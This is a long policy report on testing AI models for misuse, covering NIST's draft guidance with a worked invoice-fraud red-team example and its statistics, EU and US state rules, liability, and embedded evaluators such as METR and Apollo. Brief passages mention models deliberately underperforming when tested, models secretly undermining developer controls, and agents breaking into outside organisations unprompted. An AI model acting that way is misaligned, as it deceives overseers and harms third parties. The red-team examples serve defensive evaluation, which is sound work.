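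A test of the original model would miss what such retraining adds. A test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss would catch it, but could require the testers to build an illegal image generator. The act seems to allow this, since the list of crimes includes a new offence of making or adapting such a generator. It is less clear that any minister should authorise it, because a leaked copy could produce abuse images indefinitely. Testers might learn enough by retraining a model on legal substitute material and measuring how quickly its safeguards fail.

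### The position in the United States

US federal law also prohibits realistic computer-generated sexual images of children, and as of 2025 it had no equivalent of Britain's authorised testers. A US developer that tested its model by trying to generate such images would have had to trust prosecutors to accept its motives.

Britain's scheme would only partly help American companies. The defence applies to crimes under UK law, so it would not protect xAI or OpenAI from prosecution in the United States for tests they run in California. They could have an authorised British body do the testing and send back only scores, not images. The company would have to agree to give that body access to the model before release.

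## How findings become a risk-mitigation plan under NIST's draft guidance

After a bad test result, a company has to decide what to change, who will change it and whether to launch the product in the meantime. NIST's draft AI 800-1 sets seven objectives for managing the risk of misuse: identify the risk, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and tell the public how the company has done this. NIST recommends 20 voluntary practices for meeting these objectives.

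### A draft with no final version

NIST published a first draft of the guidance in July 2024 and a longer one in January 2025, and took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. It does not seem to have published a final version. According to Digital Policy Alert's regulation tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, NIST has been processing the comments since then.

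The US AI Safety Institute, which wrote the draft, has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On its NIST web page of the same name, the office says it makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The page does not mention AI 800-1, and its examples of risks do not include the sexual images of children and real adults that the draft covers.

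NIST has kept working on narrower subjects. It has drafted AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, according to ExecutiveGov, and its AI 800-4 collects current practices and problems in monitoring AI after release. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, is about AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. That excludes repurposing, in which a malicious user tells the system what to do. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes harm from misuse among the incidents that companies should prepare for, and announces plans to update the agency's guidelines on responding to them.

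CAISI has little money for such work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Companies can still use AI 800-1 as a checklist, but doing so is voluntary.

### Planning before there is anything to test

Suppose an eight-person firm is building an e-mail assistant for small businesses, using a language model it rents from a larger company. The assistant reads a customer's mailbox, drafts replies in the customer's style and chases unpaid invoices. NIST wrote the draft mainly for companies that train large models, but it advises firms that build on those models, like this one, to start from the model developer's information about risks and to focus particularly on safeguards and monitoring.

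Before training a model, a developer can only forecast what it will be able to do. NIST suggests studying similar models already in wide use, which it calls proxy models, to see how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards have held up. Weaker models are informative too, because if one already helps with a crime, a stronger one probably will. If the forecast is uncertain, the developer should test more often during development and plan for more safeguards than it expects to need. The eight-person firm can get much of its forecast from OpenAI's reports on banned accounts, which show fraud networks using ChatGPT for translation, paperwork and persuasion.

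The firm then writes its threat profiles. In one of them, a fraudster pays for an ordinary subscription and imports a batch of stolen e-mails between a supplier and its customers. The fraudster wants to pose as the supplier, tell the customers that its bank details have changed, and collect their next payments. That takes a chain of tasks:

1. Steal the e-mails.
2. Find invoices that will soon fall due.
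3. Write to the customers in the supplier's style.
4. Answer their questions.
5. Receive the money and move it before anyone notices.

The assistant could help with tasks 2, 3 and 4. It can't steal the e-mails or launder the money, so the fraudster still needs criminal skills or partners.

NIST points out that one ability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a government would use it differently. Here, a dishonest bookkeeper at one of the firm's customers needs a separate profile. That person already has the real correspondence, so a safeguard that checks for imported e-mails would not detect the bookkeeper.

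For each profile, NIST asks developers to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate should account for how many people might try, what tools they already have and what other barriers they face. Any chatbot can write one convincing letter about new bank details, so most of the assistant's marginal risk comes from being able to work through a whole stolen mailbox in an afternoon. NIST also suggests comparing past predictions with what people later did with similar models. OpenAI could have used such a comparison before it capped the length of GPT-3's output to stop propaganda.

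As the last step before building, the company matches each worrying ability with a mitigation and writes down what it will do if tests show the mitigation is too weak. The firm in the example plans to rely on the rented model's refusals. If these fail, it will delay the launch and add protections of its own. Agreeing to this is much easier before anyone has announced a launch date.

A company that trains its own model also has to consider theft. NIST advises against developing a model whose safety depends on keeping it secret unless the company can protect it adequately. It also recommends changing or halting development if the risk of theft rises.

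### What a red team needs

NIST wants the developer to give the red team a definite goal, a measure of success and a reason to work hard, because a team told only to "find problems" can report almost anything, or find nothing and claim to have tried. In the example, the goal is to make the assistant write a message to a customer, in a supplier's style, that gives new bank details. The firm shows each draft to a bookkeeper outside the project, and an attempt succeeds if the bookkeeper would have believed the message as written.

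NIST recommends choosing testers who can do the task, are independent of the developer and have no incentive to fail. This is awkward at an eight-person firm, where everyone's salary depends on the launch. The firm could pay two outsiders, one with experience investigating fraud, and promise them a bonus for each success.

The developer should also compare the team's skill, money and time with those of a real offender. Two testers with three days are at a disadvantage against a fraudster with months. NIST suggests making up for such gaps by giving the team better access or splitting a difficult task into parts. The team should know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker could find out. The firm can tell its testers exactly which requests the assistant refuses and give them a ready-made mailbox of invented correspondence, so they don't have to spend time on task 1.

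Testers may also need legal protection, because the terms of service forbid what they are trying to do. Boulanin and colleagues report that AI companies' terms usually discourage or effectively prevent independent experts from red-teaming released models. NIST recommends that companies waive these terms for their red teams and promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who act in good faith.

Offenders' access can range from a chat window to the model's weights, and NIST advises finding the lowest level of access at which the red team succeeds. For the assistant, the levels might be a free trial, a paid account, and a paid account that can import old mail in bulk. If the team succeeds only with bulk import, the firm can restrict that feature without affecting other users. Checking the identity of paying customers will not help much if a free trial is enough.

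NIST also suggests testing the model without its safeguards, with them, and as part of the finished product. Suppose the testers succeed in eight of ten attempts on the model without safeguards, in one of ten when it is trained to refuse, and in six of ten inside the assistant. The refusals work in a chat window, but the product undoes most of their effect, perhaps because the attack looks like an ordinary request to reply to an e-mail. The firm would have missed this if it had relied on the model developer's published results. Developers that train their own models should begin testing during training, when they can still change the data.

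Tests also differ in how closely they resemble the crime. A few match it, such as an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system. Others use a safe substitute, a single step of the crime, a different task that needs similar skills, or an easier task. Failure at a necessary step is strong evidence that the model can't carry out the whole crime, but success at one step is much weaker evidence that it can. The firm's test uses a safe substitute, with invented companies and messages that nobody sends, so it can't show how many real customers would pay without phoning the supplier first.

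### What ten failures can show

Suppose the firm's testers try ten times to produce the fraudulent message and fail each time. Ten attempts are too few to show that the product is safe.

If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰. For p = 10 per cent, this is about 35 per cent, so a product that helps a fraudster one time in ten would pass the test more than a third of the time. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with ten failures, testers usually look for the p at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

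(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 26 per cent, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound. This bound falls slowly as the number of attempts grows.

| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest success rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For larger tests, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. A firm that wants to rule out a rate above 1 per cent needs about 300 attempts with no successes.

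Even these figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what an offender would do. Ten rewordings of one request are closer to one independent attempt than to ten. If the testers never ask in Polish, 300 failed attempts in English don't show how the system responds in Polish. The bound also applies to a single attempt, and fraudsters can try again. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

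The firm now sets its release rule. Testers will make 60 varied attempts, and the upper bound on the success rate must be below 5 per cent, so none may succeed. The assistant must also handle at least 97 of 100 genuine notices of changed bank details without trouble, because one that blocked them all would pass the first test but be useless to honest suppliers. The firm chose both limits itself, since NIST leaves them to the developer.

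In the full test, 33 of the 60 attempts succeed. The rented model refuses when a request mentions fraud, but the fraudster has no reason to mention it. Importing old mail, listing unpaid invoices and announcing a new bank account are all features the firm advertises. By its own rule, the firm has to delay the launch.

### Choosing a repair

Boulanin and colleagues divide mitigations into those that developers build into a system when they design it and those that they apply when they deploy it. NIST lists many of the same measures. It warns that their effectiveness varies widely, and that a developer should have evidence that a measure works before relying on it. Nearly all of these measures also have some downside for honest users.

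| Measure | Stage | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Remove hazardous material from the training data | Design | Weaker answers for people who study the subject for good reasons, such as vaccine researchers |
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Design | Refusals of honest requests that look similar |
| Let the assistant copy only the style of people who have agreed to it | Design | A secretary can't write for a manager until the manager has confirmed |
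| Program a drone to stay out of protected areas | Design | A surveyor with permission to fly there has to arrange an exemption |
| Check users' identity | Deployment | Delay, and less privacy |
| Cap the number of messages or requests | Deployment | A supplier that really has changed banks can't tell all its customers on one day |
| Monitor accounts and suspend suspicious ones | Deployment | Less privacy, and some wrongful suspensions |
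| Release to a small group first | Deployment | Everyone else waits |

Design measures generally need less attention once in place, and some keep working after the developer loses contact with the product. Deployment measures are easier to adjust when offenders change their methods, but they work only while the developer controls access.

Boston Dynamics faces this problem with hardware, because its robot dogs belong to the customers who buy them. The company has developed detectors for armed robots, and such a detector has to tell a weapon from the cameras, sensors and mechanical arms that customers attach for inspection work. If the company uses it to shut a robot down, a false alarm could interrupt an honest customer's work. If the detector only sends a warning, an owner could avoid it by keeping the robot offline. The company has to prepare such a measure during design even though it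 takes effect long after the sale, so the two categories overlap.

Some of the most useful measures are outside the product. NIST mentions working with companies that make DNA to order to screen out dangerous sequences, and with others to protect people against AI-enabled fraud. For invoice fraud, a bank that compares the name on an account with the name on the payment might stop more thefts than any change to the assistant. The firm can't make banks do this, but it can advise its customers to call a supplier before they pay into a new account. If no available measure is enough, NIST says it may be right to delay the model's development or change the plan substantially.

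The firm decides to limit the style feature to people who have confirmed that the account may write for them, and to block requests to announce new bank details on behalf of anyone else. An outside bookkeeper who writes for a dozen small companies will have to collect a dozen confirmations. The firm considers this reasonable because each confirmation takes a minute and lasts as long as the account does.

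### Testing again and deciding

The testers return with 60 new attempts, because the engineers have seen the old ones and might have fixed only those. This time one succeeds. The tester had described the supplier's style instead of asking the assistant to copy it, and had left the bank details to be filled in at the end.

One success in 60 is a great improvement on 33, but the upper bound is now 7.7 per cent, which is above the firm's limit of 5 per cent. Changing the limit after seeing the result would defeat its purpose, so the firm keeps it and moves the check from the customer's request to the finished draft, where the wording of the request no longer matters. In a third round of 60 new attempts, none succeeds, and the assistant handles 98 of 100 genuine notices correctly, so the product passes.

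A firm that repeats the test until it passes can be misled by luck. If the true failure rate is 5 per cent, a product has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 60 attempts without a failure. Over five rounds, the chance of at least one such pass rises to about 21 per cent. The firm should therefore retest only after it has changed something, and should keep the results of every round.

A pass still leaves some risk. The true rate could be almost 5 per cent, and people will discover new ways around the check. NIST therefore recommends a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk the product may pose in use. The margin should be larger when the harm is severe or the estimate is uncertain. A developer that is still uneasy can add safeguards, take more time to measure the risk or begin with a smaller release. The firm decides to offer the assistant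 to 200 existing customers for two months, with bulk import switched off.

It also limits how often anyone can try. After three blocked drafts, the system suspends the account until an employee reviews it. A fraudster with a 5 per cent chance per attempt then has about a 14 per cent chance of succeeding within three attempts, compared with 64 per cent within 20. Opening more accounts would restore the fraudster's chances, so the limit only works if accounts are hard to open.

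NIST wants clear responsibility for responding to misuse. The firm gives the job to its head of operations, by name, and lets her switch off the style feature without asking anyone. She must do so if customers report two confirmed frauds in one month, and the feature stays off until it has passed a new test. Because the trigger is written down, she won't have to argue with the sales staff when it is met. The threshold should be low because many victims will never learn that an AI system wrote the message.

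To find misuse, NIST suggests scanning with inexpensive automated tools first and then having people review what the tools flag, which reduces cost and intrusion on privacy. It also recommends testing the detection system with red teams and practising the response. The head of operations could do this by having a friend run a mock fraud.

The last objective is disclosure. NIST wants companies to report publicly and regularly on how they tested their models, what they found and which safeguards they use, in as much detail as they can give without helping attackers. It would also like developers to tell the firms that build on their models what precautions to take, and to share verified cases of misuse with incident databases and with one another. The eight-person firm should tell the company that rents it the model about the description trick, because other firms' products probably have the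 same weakness. If xAI had published such a report before it opened Grok's image editor to X users, outsiders would know whether it had tested the feature.

### Objections and changes

According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute drew on comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society when it wrote the January 2025 version of its draft guidance.

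Some comments addressed the draft's scope, which covers deliberate misuse that threatens public safety but not accidents. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) accepted that one document can't cover everything, but stressed that developers should not take the omissions as a reason to neglect other risks. The draft also applies only to general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters. That excludes programs like MegaSyn, although NIST acknowledges in a footnote that people can misuse many smaller, specialised models too. Invoice fraud is a borderline case, because the draft's main examples are weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images. The method still suits fraud well enough, as the example shows, so the narrow scope is less of a problem than it might be.

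In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, asked NIST to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, as with chatbots. The distinction is useful because a drug company could have listed the main way to misuse a toxicity score before writing any code, while a message about new bank details is harmful or harmless depending on who sends it. The think tank also wanted more attention to networks of AI agents, in which misuse can spread from one agent to the next.

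Others objected to the document's order. In its response to the first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended arranging the objectives by stage of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. NIST kept its seven objectives but added a diagram that matches them to those stages. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the greater detail on timing.

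A more serious problem is that the draft contains no standard for how much risk is too much. NIST refers instead to the organisation's own "risk tolerances", which may reflect its legal duties. The firm in the example chose 5 per cent, but it could have chosen 30 and still followed every recommendation. Developers of more dangerous systems have the same freedom. METR's dispute with OpenAI over OpenAI's unpublished thresholds shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a release when only the developer knows the limit. NIST could have asked developers to publish their limits before testing, even though a single limit for all products would make no sense, since a 5 per cent failure rate may be tolerable for fraudulent letters but not for help with a pathogen.

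Developers of open-weight models had particular reason to worry about the draft, because several practices assume that a company can monitor its users and withdraw its model. NIST says it revised the text so that these developers could apply it in proportion, and it put more weight on marginal risk, which favours them when similar models are already available. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. For weights that people have already downloaded, NIST suggests collecting reports of misuse and asking hosting sites to deal with copies altered for harmful purposes. This is sensible but a weak substitute for monitoring, since a hosting site can't remove a copy from a criminal's computer.

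NIST also added advice for other businesses in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores, and long appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. These additions make the draft more useful to specialists, but the extra length doesn't help very small firms.

### Small firms

Few smaller companies do anything like this. Those that Boulanin and colleagues consulted commonly said that they seldom gave dual use priority and were much less prepared for it than the major AI companies. They typically have nobody in-house who can develop a policy on their products' risks, and often lack the vocabulary to describe those risks. Boulanin and colleagues call some of this evidence anecdotal, and companies that agree to discuss the subject with a peace research institute are probably more interested in it than most, so smaller companies as a whole may be even less prepared.

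They think universities are partly to blame because science and engineering courses rarely cover such risks. They recommend that smaller companies use the growing body of free online material and ask outside specialists to help assess their models. They also recommend that governments and industry bodies write guidance for companies of this size.

NIST allows for differences in size and resources and describes its practices as examples, not requirements. But it doesn't say which of the 20 practices a small firm should do first. Each practice has a list of suggested records, and a firm would need a full-time employee to produce them all.

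Following a single finding takes much less work. At five minutes an attempt, the three rounds of 60 in the example take 15 hours, plus the bookkeeper's time and a few days of engineering. For a small firm, the harder part is probably thinking of the fraudster in the first place. If the firm had spent an hour with someone who has investigated invoice fraud before designing the style feature, it might have asked for confirmations from the start.

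## What the law requires and who checks a developer's tests

NIST's guidance on misuse testing is voluntary. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate each model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the serious risks they find, and report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws on the same subject.

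### Which models and harms the EU rules cover

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations). A Code of Practice describes one way to comply. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led work on the Code's safety chapter assumed that only five to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might soon cross the threshold.

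The threshold may also miss models that matter. Training the larger gpt-oss model took OpenAI 2.1 million chip-hours. If each chip performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a typical rate, the total was 2.1 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a third of the threshold, so the Act would not automatically have required the kind of testing OpenAI did. The European Commission can still extend the requirement to a smaller model by designating it.

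Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or powerful people; and loss of human control over a model. The first three are largely about repurposing.

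Ordinary fraud is not on the list. The chapter mentions sexual images of children, and intimate images made without consent, as risks that signatories should consider. But a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a much weaker model can edit a photograph to make someone appear undressed. The chapter also covers models rather than finished products, although signatories must take account of the software that people will foreseeably build around a model. X's decision to let strangers edit each other's photographs would therefore have been at most background to an assessment of Grok. The EU's new ban on tools that make such sexual images and its rules for online platforms fit this case better.

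### How hard developers must try

Signatories run quick tests at points they choose during development and a full assessment before release. In the full assessment, their efforts to draw out the model's capabilities must at least match what the malicious users in their risk scenarios could do. If a scenario involves a group with a million dollars for retraining, a few afternoons of prompting would not be enough. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms when it detects a test.

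The safety chapter calls for capability tests and safeguard tests. Testers should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it, including against jailbreaks and further training.

Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A developer can do without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify as similarly safe, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one, apart from negligible differences, and must not create a materially different way for harm to happen. OpenAI's gpt-oss would probably not have qualified by comparison with o3, even where it scored lower, because OpenAI published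 its weights, which allowed retraining that o3's users could not do.

Under the Code, as under NIST's draft, developers set their own limits on risk. But the Code requires the limits for the four listed risks to be measurable, and developers must justify them, leave a safety margin and stop if a model exceeds them. They must also defend their reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This is an improvement on limits that only the developer has seen, but it still doesn't give the public a common standard.

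### What the Commission receives and can enforce

By the time a signatory releases a model, it must normally give the AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable. The report contains the test results, the elicitation methods and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random samples make it harder for the developer to show only the model's best behaviour. The developer can't redact this report unless national security law requires it. The public gets only a summary, and only if that is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

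If a model contributes to serious harm, the developer has between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own tests and order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These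 measures would have little effect on a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office wanted more information than OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about agents that broke into outside organisations. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. The agents had acted without instructions, so the dispute may not settle how the Commission would treat a developer that tested poorly for misuse.

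Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The postponement does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, but staffing may limit them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Code's drafters had wanted 100 people in the safety unit.

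### The three state laws

California's SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU figure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, and summarise the results when they release a model. A developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law, but a weak framework may be legal because the law doesn't prescribe any test.

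A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon can count. Information doesn't count if it is already public in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This is a form of marginal risk with a sensible limit, because a developer can cite a textbook but not a rival's model. Developers therefore can't excuse a gradual rise in risk by citing each other's releases.

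New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework and gives developers much less time to report an incident. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, describes these duties and the fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Illinois law is similar but adds annual independent audits, the first that any state has required of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

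| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Testing | Developer follows and reports on its own method | Through the developer's framework | Through the developer's framework |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

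California's definition of a reportable incident leaves out most known misuse. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but the spying operation that used Claude Code reached only a few organisations and probably did far too little harm to qualify. In the EU, the five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches might well have applied.

Illinois's audits could make it harder for developers to ignore their frameworks. But if auditors check only whether a developer followed its framework, they can confirm that it ran the promised tests without judging whether a determined fraudster or hacker would have done better than the testers.

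### Liability for misuse that nobody tested for

Victims of misuse may also sue the developer. Product-liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm that defective products cause, but courts have not settled when an AI system that helps a criminal counts as defective.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, which the directive's preamble extends to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration. Deliberate fraud is a poor match for that example. But a manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim when a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, so a criminal's involvement doesn't automatically protect the developer.

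Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data, so a company that paid a fraudulent invoice could not. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which means a woman who became ill after strangers sexualised her photograph might have a claim.

Under these rules, a manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant, so failing to test is a weak excuse. The defence should fail if two days of red-teaming would have exposed the problem.

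In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which influences many state courts, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. In Grok's case, a lawyer could propose the obvious alternative of letting only the person who posted a photograph have it edited. A victim of a chatbot-written scam letter would find it much harder to propose an alternative, because a chatbot needs the same ability to write ordinary business letters.

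American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. A criminal's deliberate act may break the legal link between the design and the harm. Developers may argue that Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content, covers what their models write. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let claims about the design of a chatbot app proceed. The ruling came early in the case and concerned harm to the app's user, so it is a limited guide to cases in which a user harms someone else.

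A test can create evidence against the company that ran it. If a red team warns about a misuse and managers ignore the warning, a victim's lawyer can use the report to show that the harm was foreseeable. Some companies may therefore prefer not to test. But that is risky too, because a court could treat the lack of testing as carelessness, particularly if competitors routinely test for the same misuse.

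### Assessors inside the laboratories

METR reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss work from outside the company, under a non-disclosure agreement. A similar arrangement applied in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Since then, both OpenAI and Anthropic have let assessors work inside their companies.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR staff were getting employee-like access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six people have company computers, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

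OpenAI then published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It signed agreements with METR and with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave or work internally. Each agreement has its own scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests.

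| Arrangement | Access | What the company can remove | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, including a version without guardrails, and its raw reasoning | Anything, since OpenAI had to approve the text | Only with approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Narrow redactions | No company veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, data, records and staff, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, including evidence | Two reports, with limits on what staff said |

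*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

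Mowshowitz argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Other safety researchers make the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They have a good case, since an assessor who can see only what was agreed beforehand may miss problems nobody anticipated.

Anthropic's terms are broader, but the company can still redact a lot. In November METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, so readers at least know that they can't properly check the estimate.

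Most of this work does not test for repurposing. At OpenAI, Apollo is looking for models that secretly undermine their developers' controls, METR is examining misaligned behaviour in a large training run, and Transluce is reviewing tests for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, whose subject is much closer to repurposing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began earlier in development. But a malicious customer usually gets the finished model, so testing that version remains essential. Assessors who arrive earlier could still check how the company chose its threat profiles and whether it changed a threshold after seeing the scores.

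### How independent the assessors are

Gyges (2026) makes the strongest attack on Anthropic's arrangement with METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluding that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

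METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. It also reported the redactions, which a captive assessor probably would not have done. The EU Code defines independence mainly as having no financial, operational or management dependence, and METR seems to come close to meeting that definition. Friendships between assessors and developers' staff are harder to regulate, especially in a field where few people have the necessary skills.

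Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make models safer, but the public has little reason to treat it as an audit.

A developer's power to end the arrangement matters more than social ties. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't send them away. An assessor that depends on a company's permission may soften its criticism to keep its access, even if nobody asks it to. The Commission's power to demand access to a model avoids this problem, and Illinois's audits may partly avoid it if developers can't skip a year. It would probably work best for regulators to guarantee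 access for assessors such as METR, which would supply expertise that regulators lack.

### What to publish

Anthropic withholds some safety information because it could help malicious users, and some because it is commercially sensitive, like details of computing and training. The first reason is sound. A working jailbreak is useful to every attacker until the developer blocks it, and a detailed answer about a pathogen stays dangerous indefinitely. Even publishing a score can help attackers choose which model to download, for example if it shows that a retrained open-weight model outperforms experts at a hazardous task.

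Commercial sensitivity deserves more suspicion as a reason for redaction, because a company gains from hiding bad results as well as trade secrets, and readers can't tell which a redacted paragraph contains. SB 53 deals with this partly by requiring developers to describe what they redacted and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions has a similar purpose.

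Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Saebo and colleagues, for example, published how many requests of each kind they used, so anyone can compare GPT-6 Astra's score with the score a crude rule would get.

In most cases a developer could publish the threshold it set beforehand, the attacker's assumed skill and budget, the number of attempts, the results and the decision that followed. It would share the prompts, the harmful answers and any unfixed flaws only with regulators and vetted assessors. For the riskiest results on open-weight models, it might publish only whether the model crossed the threshold and have an outside assessor confirm it.

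The EU Code requires a full report to regulators but much less disclosure to the public. It does more to protect independent researchers who test released models. A signatory may not retaliate against researchers who follow its safety rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, which gives it about six weeks to fix a weakness before the public can read about it.
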